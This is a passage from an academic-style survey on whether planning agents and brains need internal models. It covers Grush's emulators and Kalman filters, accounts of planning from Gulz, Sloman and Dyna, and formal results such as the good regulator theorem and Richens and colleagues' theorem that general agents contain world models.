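2. The emulator combines the copy with its latest estimate of the arm's state. It predicts the arm's next state and the sensory signal which that state should produce.
3. When the real signal arrives, the emulator subtracts the predicted signal from it to get an error.
4. It uses some fraction of the error to correct its estimate, and the corrected estimate is the starting point for the next prediction.

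The emulator could be a large table of past commands and their results. Grush assumes a more structured emulator, which he calls an articulated model. In such a model, one group of neurons might fire at a rate that corresponds to the elbow's angle and excite another group that corresponds to the arm's inertia, just as the angle affects the inertia in the real arm. Because limbs grow and muscles weaken, the emulator must slowly adjust how it predicts.

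The mathematics comes from the Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to estimate the state of a system from imperfect measurements. Let b(t) be a list of numbers describing the body at time t, such as the angles and speeds of the joints. With Grush's letters slightly changed, the body and the sensory signal S(t) follow these equations:

- b(t) = V b(t−1) + e(t) + n(t)
- S(t) = O b(t) + m(t)

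The matrix V describes how the body would change without any outside influence, e(t) is the effect of the motor command, and n(t) is unpredictable disturbance, such as a muscle twitch. The matrix O describes how the state of the body determines the signal, and m(t) is noise in the sensors. The emulator receives the commands and the signal but has no direct access to b(t). It computes a prediction p(t) and then a corrected estimate q(t):

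- p(t) = V q(t−1) + e(t)
- q(t) = p(t) + K [S(t) − O p(t)]

The expression in square brackets is the sensory error, and K, the Kalman gain, determines how much the error changes the estimate. K should be higher when the senses are more reliable and the body is harder to predict.

Navigators solved the same problem long before engineers did. Suppose a ship was 10 miles from port at the last reading and its engines should have carried it 2 miles farther out since then. The navigator predicts 12 miles. If a bearing on a lighthouse suggests 13 miles and the gain is 0.25, the navigator moves the estimate a quarter of the way from 12 to 13, which gives 12.25 miles.

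When K is zero, the last equation becomes q(t) = p(t). The estimate then depends only on the previous estimate, the matrix V and the commands, so signals from the senses don't affect it. A navigator in thick fog works this way, but the ship is still moving. Offline use also requires blocking the commands before they reach the muscles, while copies still go to the emulator. Similarly, a navigator at anchor can pencil in where a day's sailing would take the ship. Grush explains motor imagery, the experience of moving one's body in imagination, as the normal circuit with both changes made.

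Motor output may not be completely blocked when people imagine moving. A note to *The emulation theory of representation* (2004) points out that their heart rate and metabolic activity often rise, and that their muscles may be slightly active too. Grush's theory requires only that the visible movement be suppressed.

People take about as long to imagine a movement as to perform it, and brain scans show activity in many motor areas while they imagine it. These findings support Grush's account, but they equally support a simpler one, in which imagery is just the controller running while disconnected from the body. Grush objects that a command to the muscles and a feeling of movement are different kinds of signal, so something has to turn the first into the second. Similarly, a pilot who moves her hands and feet in an empty room gets no instrument readings. She needs a flight simulator to produce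 them, and the emulator plays that role in the brain.

Grush also uses emulators to explain why some people can move a phantom limb and others cannot. People whose arm was paralysed for some time before its amputation often cannot move the phantom arm, while people who lost a working arm often can. During the paralysis, the emulator may have learned that commands to the arm produce no movement. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because Grush heard about the pattern from a colleague in conversation, and he acknowledges that other cases of paralysis suggest that emulators do not always adapt in this way.

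### Whether a running emulator is detached

*Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on a 1999 paper by Andy Clark and Grush, uses fast reaching to explain why a brain would contain an emulator. The brain needs at least 200 to 500 milliseconds from the start of a movement before it can use feedback from the limb, yet people make what appear to be corrections within the first 70 milliseconds. Feedback from the limb arrives too late to guide these corrections, but an emulator's predicted feedback is available sooner because it does not have to travel to the arm and back. Operators of chemical plants face a similar problem when a reaction has already gone wrong by the time their instruments show it.

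The argument assumes that the early adjustments are corrections. If the controller had included them in its commands from the start, it would not have needed a prediction. Grush describes an experiment that avoids this difficulty. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995) had people move a hand without seeing it and then judge where it was. People tended to overestimate how far the hand had moved. The error grew with the duration of the movement up to about one second and then shrank. A Kalman filter produces this pattern because at first it has only its own predictions, whose errors add up, and later it uses feedback to correct them. The researchers argued that neither commands nor sensation alone could explain the result.

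Clark and Grush proposed the emulator as the minimal case of genuine internal representation. According to the slides, calling its states representations helps to explain the circuit, although a sceptic might say, as with reflexes, that it adds nothing. If we know that a unit represents the angle of the elbow, we can explain why it has its connections and why quite different circuits, including a table of past results, could do the same job.

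A more serious objection is that the emulator is not detached from the arm during a reach, because the arm is always there and its signals keep correcting the emulator. *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), a blog post about a book by the philosopher Anthony Chemero, defines a representation as being in constant causal contact with its target if the target is causing the representation whenever the representation is present. A representation is decouplable if it can sometimes do its job without such contact. The emulator's prediction at 70 milliseconds concerns a position from which no signal has yet arrived, so the emulator is a fraction of a second ahead of the signals it receives.

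The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith would not consider so small a gap enough. He thinks a frog represents a fly if its knowledge of the fly can survive a complete loss of contact, such as when the fly goes out of sight, but not if it merely tracks the fly. Chemero considers this too strict because it excludes many states that psychologists want to call representations.

According to the slides, the objection is partly right. An emulator that always ran just ahead of action and could never run separately might only carry information about the arm and not stand in for it. In the slides, the important division is therefore offline use, where the same circuit can support imagination and planning. This seems right, because a present command and present sensations determine the state of an emulator that can only run alongside the body, so it has no detached representations in Gärdenfors's sense.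 Blocking the senses and muscles does not guarantee detachment, however. If the sight of a cup triggers an imagined reach for it, the reach is offline but cued. For the reach to be detached, a want or an earlier thought must be able to start it.

What the emulator models also matters. Chemero did not make emulators the main target of his attack on representation, partly because they were designed to represent parts of the agent. This leaves open how a representation could be about the environment. Grush's ship example suggests an answer, since the ship's position depends on the coastline as well as the engines. He also applies the same circuit to visual scenes that change as the viewer moves.

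Running offline also makes it harder to explain how a representation can be right or wrong. *Representation* (2004), a commentary published with Grush's article, asks how he can account for this normativity. In ordinary use, the sensory error shows that an estimate is wrong. With the gain at zero, the error has no effect, so nothing corrects someone who imagines a reach incorrectly. The imagined reach is still wrong, but only because a real one would have gone differently.

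### What planning adds

An emulator predicts the result of a command, but something else must decide which commands to try and what to do with the results. In *The Planning of Action as a Cognitive and Biological Phenomenon*, Gulz (1991) explains the test that Gärdenfors took from her. A planner generates a partially ordered set of instructions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. "Partially ordered" means that some steps must come before others, while the rest can come in any order.

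In one of Gulz's examples, a hungry woman thinks of baking scones with nuts, but she has no nutcracker and the nearby shop is closed. She considers buying a nutcracker but rejects the idea. Then she remembers a friend who cracked walnuts with a garlic press, and decides to try that and to ask the neighbours if it fails. Gulz treats this accepting and rejecting of ideas as part of planning. Her definition implies that a planner must be able to represent possible situations, represent and evaluate what its own actions would do to them, and handle these representations without immediately acting on them. She does not require it to have language or be conscious of its planning.

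Much purposeful behaviour fails this test. A digger wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She may repeat this many times. Gulz calls this a routine. A program, in her terms, is more flexible because it has a goal and alternative ways of reaching it, but an animal may have inherited or learned it ready-made. A plan is a program that the animal itself has put together and tested before acting.

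Having a goal in mind is not enough either. A monkey reaching for a fruit can compare its hand's position with the position it wants and adjust the movement as it goes. When an animal plans, it compares the goal with the predicted results of actions it has not performed. The emulator can help with both, so finding one in an animal's brain does not show that the animal plans.

A plan also need not cover every detail. Someone who plans to knock down a fruit with a stick can leave the grip, the throw and the first bite to routines. Gulz suggests looking for novelty and flexibility as signs of planning, but says neither is necessary or sufficient. She also criticises classic AI planning programs, which could only plan. An animal has other things to do, so it needs a way to decide when planning is worth the time.

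Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist, has tried to fit planning into a complete architecture with three kinds of process. Reactive processes respond directly to conditions, deliberative processes consider possibilities, and what he calls meta-management monitors and redirects the other two. Sloman (2008) stresses in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* that all three run at once. An "alarm" mechanism can also make an animal freeze or flee before deliberation finishes. It has to use fast, crude pattern recognition, so it sometimes gives false alarms.

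An animal must still detect danger, which limits how far it can safely go offline. A deer that ignored all its senses while considering a route to the river could miss an approaching predator. The gain on sensory input should fall to zero in the circuit that imagines the route, while other circuits continue to respond to sounds and movement. Offline use is therefore better understood as a property of a process than of the whole animal.

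In other writings, Sloman argues that full deliberation requires a system that can build descriptions of situations that do not exist by combining familiar elements in new ways. The system also needs a long-term store of knowledge about what actions do in various conditions, and a temporary workspace for holding and comparing several possibilities. An animal can choose between options without deliberating in this sense. If the sight of food activates approach, the sight of a rival activates retreat, and the animal makes whichever response is stronger, it has chosen without representing the outcome of either.

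The descriptions should also divide the world into a manageable number of pieces. Three options at each of ten steps give 59,049 possible sequences, which a computer can search easily. If each step could be any of a continuous range of movements, no list of sequences would be complete. Sloman (2011), in *Comments on "The Emulating Interview... with Rick Grush"*, uses this point against Grush's suggestion that a person interacts with a model in the same way as with the thing modelled. A useful model may be made of discrete parts even though the world is not. Using a model can also have different results from using the real thing, since a flight simulator cannot take anyone to another continent.

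Sloman's other example is a pair of meshed gear wheels. A child can find out by trial that the wheels always turn in opposite directions, and an emulator could learn to predict this. An older person can work out that they must if the cogs are rigid and cannot pass through each other. Ordinary planning can rely on predictions like the child's, but the older person also knows under what conditions a plan that used the gears would fail.

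### Two levers

A simple choice shows the difference between storing an action's value and calculating it. A hungry animal has learned that lever A gives one food with probability 0.8 and lever B gives another with probability 0.9. The first food is worth 10 to the animal and the second 6. On average, pressing A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and pressing B is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the animal presses A. Then, away from the levers, A's food makes the animal ill and loses all its value.

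| When it returns to the levers | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using stored values | 8 | 5.4 | A |
| Using a world model | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | B |

The stored value of A stays at 8 because the animal has not pressed the lever since it fell ill. With a world model, the animal predicts which food A will give and then looks up that food's current value. Psychologists use this procedure, called outcome devaluation, to test real animals.

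The world model has to predict the food itself, and a separate process has to evaluate the food according to the animal's present state. If the model predicted only "a reward of 10 with probability 0.8", the illness would not change that prediction, and the animal would go on choosing A.

Choosing B also doesn't prove that the animal predicts which food a lever will deliver. It could avoid A simply because its disposition to press A works only when it wants A's food, which is how Papineau suspects that rats store such knowledge. Even a real prediction from lever to food has only one step, but Gulz's definition requires the animal to put several instructions together.

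A system can also combine stored values with a world model. Around 1990, the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced a design called Dyna, which learns both from the same experience. Between real actions, it picks situations it has met before, uses the world model to predict the result of an action there, and updates its stored values as if that result had occurred.

Suppose a Dyna agent has the animal's stored values and a model that predicts the food, and has learned that A's food is now worthless. Each imagined press moves A's stored value a tenth of the way toward zero. The value falls from 8 to 7.2, 6.48, 5.83 and then 5.25, so after four imagined presses it is below B's value. An agent with the same learning rate but only stored values would have to press the real lever four times.

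When the Dyna agent returns to the levers, it chooses B by looking up stored values, as a model-free agent does. A record of its internal activity at that moment would show no planning, because the planning happened earlier. Dyna is still not a planner by Gulz's definition, because it improves its choices one situation at a time and does not need to write out a route to a goal.

### Keeping suppositions apart from facts

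In Grush's equations, the same quantity q(t) is the estimated position of the real arm and, when the emulator runs offline, the position of the imagined one. If someone with her hands in her lap imagines raising an arm, q(t) will represent a raised arm, and when she then starts to move, her first commands will be based on the wrong position. The emulator could save the real estimate before it begins to imagine, or the brain could have a second emulator, but the equations include neither. In the interview that Sloman discusses, Grush says that the user of a model has to know, in some sense, that its state represents a hypothetical situation, and that the model does not show this.

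The psychologist Alan Leslie addressed a similar problem in a 1987 paper on pretend play. A two-year-old holds a banana to her ear and talks into it as if it were a telephone. If pretending changed her ordinary representation of the banana, she would start to believe false things about bananas and telephones. Leslie proposed that her mind copies the ordinary representation and puts the copy in something like quotation marks, where "it is a telephone" does not have its usual consequences for what she believes. He called this separation of a representation from its normal consequences "decoupling", whereas Sterelny used the word for a representation without a fixed response.

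Leslie also held that the quoted copy is linked to a person and an attitude, as in "Mother pretends that this banana is a telephone". He wanted the same mechanism to explain how children understand other people's pretence. A planner working alone would need the quotation marks but not the link to a person and an attitude, since it can suppose that a bridge is closed without representing anyone as supposing it.

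In 2000, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea beyond pretence. Much useful information is true only at a certain time or place, according to a certain person, or on a certain assumption. They argued that the mind has to attach tags recording these limits, together with rules for when a tag may be removed. Without tags, it would store every supposition as a fact. Someone who assumes that the bridge is closed can conclude that she will be late, but the conclusion must carry the same tag as the assumption. If she learns that the bridge is closed, she can remove both tags.

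Sloman suggests that a system can hold information in "encapsulated" modes that keep it from being used in the normal way. Planning would need such a mode, as would telling stories, asking questions, remembering how things used to be, and thinking about how things are elsewhere. None of these requires other minds, but the system could use the same mechanism to represent someone who believes there are fairies in his garden, without coming to believe in fairies itself.

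Dyna has a very crude form of the same protection. Its imagined experiences change its stored values but not its world model, which learns only from real events. If the model also learned from its own predictions, each prediction would count as new evidence for itself. So a system can keep suppositions apart from facts without having the thought "this is only a supposition", as long as supposed information can't reach certain parts of the system.

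### Models of the body and models of the mind

A planner has to represent some facts about itself, including what its body can do, because one animal may be able to jump a gap that would kill another. It also needs the indexical representation of its own location that Brinck and Gärdenfors describe. They claim that a rat in a maze can do without imagining itself elsewhere. That may be true of a rat that only uses a map, but it is less plausible for one that tests routes step by step in a model. To predict what lies beyond the second junction while it is still at the entrance, such a rat must give its model a starting position at the second junction. The part of the model that represents the rat's own position must therefore be able to take values that are false at the time, though the rat need not have any concept of itself.

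Planning for the future can also require a model of one's own needs. Gulz describes two friends, Anita and Irene, on the last evening of a holiday. Irene wants to go out. Anita is not tired, but she stays behind because she knows she will be tired on the boat the next day. Irene is planning for present needs, which Gulz calls immediate planning, while Anita is planning for future needs, which Gulz calls anticipatory planning. Anticipatory planning requires a representation of an internal state, here tiredness. Because tiredness is not itself a representation, Anita could in principle plan for it without thinking about her own thoughts.

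Two well-known theories involve more elaborate self-models, though they were developed to explain consciousness rather than planning. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *Being No One* (2003) that the conscious self is the content of a model that the system does not recognise as a model. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain contains an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention. This model would help the brain control attention, just as a model of the arm helps it control the arm. Graziano thinks the schema is also why people say they are aware of things. An attention schema might well help a planner keep to one problem at a time, but neither Gulz's definition nor Dyna requires one.

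Meta-management comes closest to making a planner represent its own representations. A system with this layer can detect that it keeps considering the same plan, or that its usual way of solving a problem is failing, and switch to another. This requires some information about its own information. Simpler controls can do part of this, however. A chess program can stop searching when its time runs out without representing any of its evaluations as evaluations. Sloman warns that looking inward is a form of perception and can go wrong like any other. A self-monitoring layer therefore does not guarantee that the planner will correct its mistakes.

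### Removing the parts one at a time

A working design shows that its parts are enough for a task, but not that every system needs them to do it. We can find out what a part contributes by imagining the design without it. Each row below describes the design with only one part removed.

| Part removed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Lasting internal state | Nothing stands for an object once the senses stop registering it, and the system cannot carry one predicted step over to the next. |
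| World model | The system has only stored values, so it goes back to lever A after the food has become worthless. |
| Copies of commands as input to the model | The system can predict what will happen next, as a tide predictor does, but not what would happen if it acted differently. |
| Control of the gain | The senses keep correcting the estimate, and an imagined raised arm sinks back toward the real one in the lap. |
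| Block on motor output | The system carries out every action it tests, including the fatal ones. |
| Separate evaluation of outcomes | The system can predict results but cannot rank them, or it ranks them by what they used to be worth. |
| Workspace for generating and ordering steps | The system can test single actions but cannot assemble them into a plan. |
| Separation of supposed from actual information | The system acts as if it had already reached the place it was thinking about. |
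| Representation of its own body and position | The system makes plans that its body cannot carry out or that start from the wrong place. |
| Representation of its own future needs | The system can plan for present hunger but not for tomorrow's. |
| Representation of its own representations | The system can still plan, but it cannot examine its own reasoning to find out why a plan failed. |

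## Mathematical proofs about whether capable agents must contain a model

To show that a task requires a certain part, researchers must prove that no system of any design could do the task without it. They have been trying to prove this about models since 1970. Their results depend on what they count as a model and what task they set the agent.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. Conant and Ashby concluded that there is no point in designing a regulator without first building a model.

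Conant and Ashby proved less than they claimed in the title of their paper. They count a regulator as good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. On cold days she turns on the heater. On hot days she can either open the vents or draw the blinds, and each of these brings the temperature to 20. She could choose between vents and blinds by tossing a coin, but that wouldn't make the temperature any more predictable. If she always makes the same choice instead, each kind of weather has exactly one response, so her responses are a function of the weather. For Conant and Ashby, this is enough to make her a model of the weather, because her responses follow the weather in a simplified form.

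The gardener who tosses a coin regulates the greenhouse just as well, but her responses are not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". As Virgo and colleagues point out, the theorem therefore shows only that some good regulators are models. John Baez and John Wentworth had made the same criticism in blog posts.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the function from situation to action may be constant. If a greenhouse is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees in all weathers, the best gardener does nothing every day. By Conant and Ashby's definition, doing nothing is then a model of the weather. Even a function that varies with the weather only maps the present situation to the present action, as a reactive system does. Conant and Ashby's theorem therefore gives no reason to think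 that good regulation requires a decoupled representation.

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more demanding result, known as the internal model principle. A controller that must remove an error completely, even if the machine differs slightly from its specification, has to contain a part that reproduces the dynamics of the disturbance. Cruise control on a long, steady hill is a simple case. If the extra throttle were proportional to the error in speed, the car would always run slightly slow, because zero error would mean no extra throttle. The controller needs an internal quantity that grows while the car is too slow and stays constant once the error is gone, just as the slope stays constant. This internal state outlasts the error that produced it, but it reproduces only the disturbance and controls only the throttle, so it cannot predict what a different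 action would do. Virgo and colleagues note that attempts to generalise Conant and Ashby's theorem often need strong assumptions, and they give this principle as an example.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider an agent that can pursue many goals in the same environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. The probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state never changes. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a limit on their error.

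The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to perform a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these in order. A cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger. This goal has a depth of 3 because it has three subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as cleaning the two rooms in either order. Its depth is then the number of subgoals in the longest alternative.

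Richens and colleagues define an agent as any rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives the next action. They assume only that the agent is competent, and nothing about how it works or how it learned. They measure competence by a failure rate δ. For every goal up to some depth n, if the best possible agent would achieve the goal with probability q, this agent must achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q. With δ = 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves half the time.

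Theorem 1 states that if n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error that satisfies

- |P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, so the estimate lies between about 0.43 and 0.57. If the agent has a failure rate of 0.9, the bound rises to about 0.22. Competence over longer goals can offset this increase, but the agent must maintain the same failure rate up to depth 1,001 to bring the bound back to 0.07.

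Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability. The estimate could then be zero, so the theorem does not show that a competent agent must know the event can happen.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a sticky door is to open when a robot pushes it. She gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

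- raise the left arm first, and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes;
- raise the right arm first, and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes.

The robot cannot influence how often the door opens. Its only real choice is which alternative to attempt, and its first action reveals that choice. If the door opens with probability 0.7, the alternatives have these chances of success:

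| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right arm |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right arm |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left arm |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left arm |

The experimenter raises k from 0 until the robot changes arms. The best possible robot changes at k = 7, which gives her the probability she was looking for, 7/10. In general, the best possible robot changes arms at the median number of openings, which always differs from the average by at most one.

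A less competent robot may change too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the worse alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore change at 6, 7 or 8, and the experimenter would learn only that the probability is roughly between 0.6 and 0.8. More pushes would narrow that range.

Each push adds two subgoals and the first action adds one more, so a goal with fifty pushes has depth 101, the depth for which the bound of 0.07 was calculated above. A tighter bound holds for a perfect agent. It changes arms within one opening of the average, which limits the error to 1/50, or 0.02.

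The rest of the environment does not affect the robot's choice, because the robot can always get back to the closed door and the goal has no deadline. The experimenter needs to see only the first action for each value of k, so the robot never has to push the door. She obtains the whole world model by repeating the procedure for each state, action and outcome. For each transition, the proof uses only the agent's competence at a small family of goals of this kind, although the theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth n.

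Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities. For the agents with the most training, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.032 with goals of depth 100. Deeper goals hardly reduced the error further, presumably because the agents' knowledge was imperfect.

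These model-based agents each learned an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from their choices alone, but it does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

### Immediate goals and changed environments

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, which must come true immediately after the agent's first action. Richens and colleagues proved in Theorem 2 that even a perfect agent with only such goals need not have a world model, because its choices place no limit on any single transition probability.

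An agent with immediate goals only has to know which action is best for each goal. Someone who always takes the left-hand road because it is more likely to lead straight to the sea would do so whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. We can infer from her choice that the left-hand road is at least as good as the right, but we can't work out the probabilities. With longer goals, the experimenter can choose a number and make the agent compare a probability with it, as with the ten pushes.

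A full set of transition probabilities still leaves out some facts about causes. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always change together. A table of probabilities for the next combination of temperature and reading does not show which one causes the other. An agent can use the table to plan for any goal as long as the environment stays the same. But if someone holds a match to the thermometer, the agent must know that the reading depends on the temperature and not the reverse. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Together, the two results imply that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

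### Chance, hidden states and uneven competence

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For an agent that randomises, the experimenter looks at which first action it chooses more often. The bound is then weaker, at about 0.11 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, fifty pushes and δ = 0.

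The failure rate must also be below one half. An agent could toss a coin for every goal of the kind in the proof. Since the number of openings is either at most k or more than k, the agent would fail half the time for every k, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

Randomness can also replace memory. Cifuentes describes two states that look the same to the agent, though it must act differently in each to reach its goal. A reactive agent that never randomises does the same thing in both, so it never reaches the goal, but one that acts at random eventually does. The goal again has no deadline, and the result might not hold with one.

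Cifuentes finds that the recovery result holds even if all states look the same to the agent. This is possible because, for the goals used in the proof, only the first action requires knowledge of the probability, and acting at random after that is the best possible strategy. The theorem assumes that the agent chooses the first action well. It does not explain how the agent could have acquired the knowledge to do so, given that it can learn nothing from its senses.

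The goals also refer to the actual states of the environment, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to the agent's observations, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

The proof also works with simpler goals. Each alternative in the door example covers many sequences, since ten pushes can produce exactly seven openings in 120 different orders. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as two openings in a row or one failure. If a perfect agent prefers the two openings, then P² is at least 1 − P, so P is at least about 0.62. By varying the lengths of the two sequences, the experimenter can determine P to any desired precision.

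Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets the conditions of Theorem 1. They prove that for any suboptimal agent and any failure rate below 1, the agent exceeds that rate on at least one goal at some depth. The proof covers deterministic agents that respond only to the current state and the goal. It does not contradict Theorem 1, which concerns goals up to a fixed depth. But Richens and colleagues also infer that an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals. That inference requires the failure rate to stay below some limit as goals get longer, and Lu and colleagues show that many agents cannot keep it there.

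They therefore look at one transition at a time. An agent may know exactly how likely a key is to turn in a lock but have a poor idea of what happens in a corridor it never uses. If it performs well on goals that depend only on the key, we can infer from its choices how likely the key is to turn. For one case with n = 100, they report an error bound of 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the formula of Richens and colleagues. To get this improvement, however, the procedure for certifying a transition needs the true probability or a good estimate of it, so it can only check an agent against an environment that is already known.

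In a 625-state maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed this check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This agent also planned with an explicit model, which was incomplete.

Poor performance is much harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. If someone keeps getting lost on the way to the station, we cannot tell from her route alone whether she has a wrong map or is misreading a good one.

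### How much an optimal policy reveals

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) find the goals in Theorem 1 unnatural. They consider an agent whose only aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, where the reward depends on the state of the environment. Its policy is a table listing one action for each state. They ask how much an observer who knows nothing about the environment would learn from being told that this table is optimal.

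In an environment with N states and m actions, learning which table is optimal gives an observer N log₂ m bits of information about the environment. If one table is optimal in a certain environment, swapping the effects of some of the actions gives another environment in which a different table is optimal. By this symmetry, each of the mᴺ possible tables is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which table is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mᴺ, and the base-2 logarithm of mᴺ is N log₂ m. The calculation assumes that all environments were equally likely to begin with, or at least that the observer had no reason to expect one action to differ from another.

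With 20 states and five actions, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the table carries about 46 bits of information about the world. A complete world model for such an environment contains 1,900 independent probabilities, far more than the table can determine. But writing the table down takes the same number of bits as it carries, so in this sense everything in an optimal table is information about the world.

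An agent that follows such a table is reactive and predicts nothing. A system can therefore carry a lot of information about its environment without having decoupled representations.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues defend a version of Conant and Ashby's claim that applies to every good regulator. Their definition of a model depends on an observer, who decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these successful combinations form a closed set, which the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then say that an agent in state x "believes" the environment is in one of the states paired with x in the closed set.

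For example, suppose a thermostat has two states, ON and OFF. The room warms by one degree per time step when the thermostat is ON and cools by one degree when it is OFF. The thermostat switches to OFF when its sensor registers 21 degrees and to ON when it registers 19. Once this cycle is under way, the thermostat is ON only when the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and OFF only when it is at 20 or 21. An observer can therefore interpret ON as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and OFF as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

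These beliefs also change in a reasonable way. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 and heats it for one step should expect 20 or 21. If the sensor then registers 21, she can rule out 20. The thermostat switches to OFF, and its new belief is "20 or 21". This is less precise than the evidence allows but consistent with it, and Virgo and colleagues permit an agent to forget. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way. The theorem applies to agents that regulate their environment and to organisms that regulate their own bodies.

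Virgo and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this generality. An observer who chose a different closed set, or a different standard of success, could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. They hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system, but that the observer chooses the interpretation.

The attributed model may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues use this difference to account for the many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. These creatures have models in the theorem's sense, but the models may be close to trivial. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and without one the theorem cannot distinguish a planner from a doorstop, because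 it applies to both.

### What the proofs leave open

Richens and colleagues avoid some of this dependence on an observer because their procedure recovers the actual transition probabilities. They contrast it with an older theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that an agent whose preferences are consistent enough behaves as if it had certain beliefs and desires. They point out that one may be able to fit such beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts completely at random, which need not have learned anything about the world.

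But their procedure requires the experimenter to know that the agent is competent and what each of its goals means. The procedure also recovers facts about the world, which may differ from the agent's own view of it. An agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and then the procedure could fail to recover that model. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure would recover the agent's own model if the agent acted almost optimally according to that model. This version cannot prove that the agent has a model, because it assumes the agent has one.

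They also state that Theorem 1 establishes that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about the form a model takes inside an agent. This limit matters for the architectural question, as the robot at the sticky door shows. Its builder could have given it a list that specified the right arm for every k up to 6 and the left arm for every k from 7. An experimenter can recover the probability of 0.7 from the position at which the entries change, but no part of the robot represents that probability.

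If someone oiled the door, a robot with a separate representation of the door's probability could update that one quantity, and all its choices would change accordingly, while a robot with the list would have to correct its entries one by one. Theorem 1 cannot distinguish the two robots, because it concerns a finished policy in an environment whose probabilities never change.

Limits on storage are a good reason to expect separate representations in very flexible agents. As Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that copes with most of them presumably stores its knowledge in a more compact form than a list for every goal. This does not follow from the theorem, however, because the proof uses few enough goals for a list.

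The same distinction applies to the claim by Richens and colleagues that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They are right if "model-free" means that the agent's policy carries no information about transitions. But an agent that chooses from stored values is model-free in the usual sense, and if it stored a value for each action in each situation and for each goal, it could satisfy Theorem 1 without ever running a model.

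The theorem also doesn't require offline use. The experimenter sets the hypothetical goals, compares the answers and calculates the probability, while the robot only responds to its current goal. To obtain the probability itself, the robot would have to set itself the same series of goals, hold back its first action each time, and register which arm it had been about to raise. It would therefore need to block its motor output and have some information about its own choices, neither of which Theorem 1 requires.

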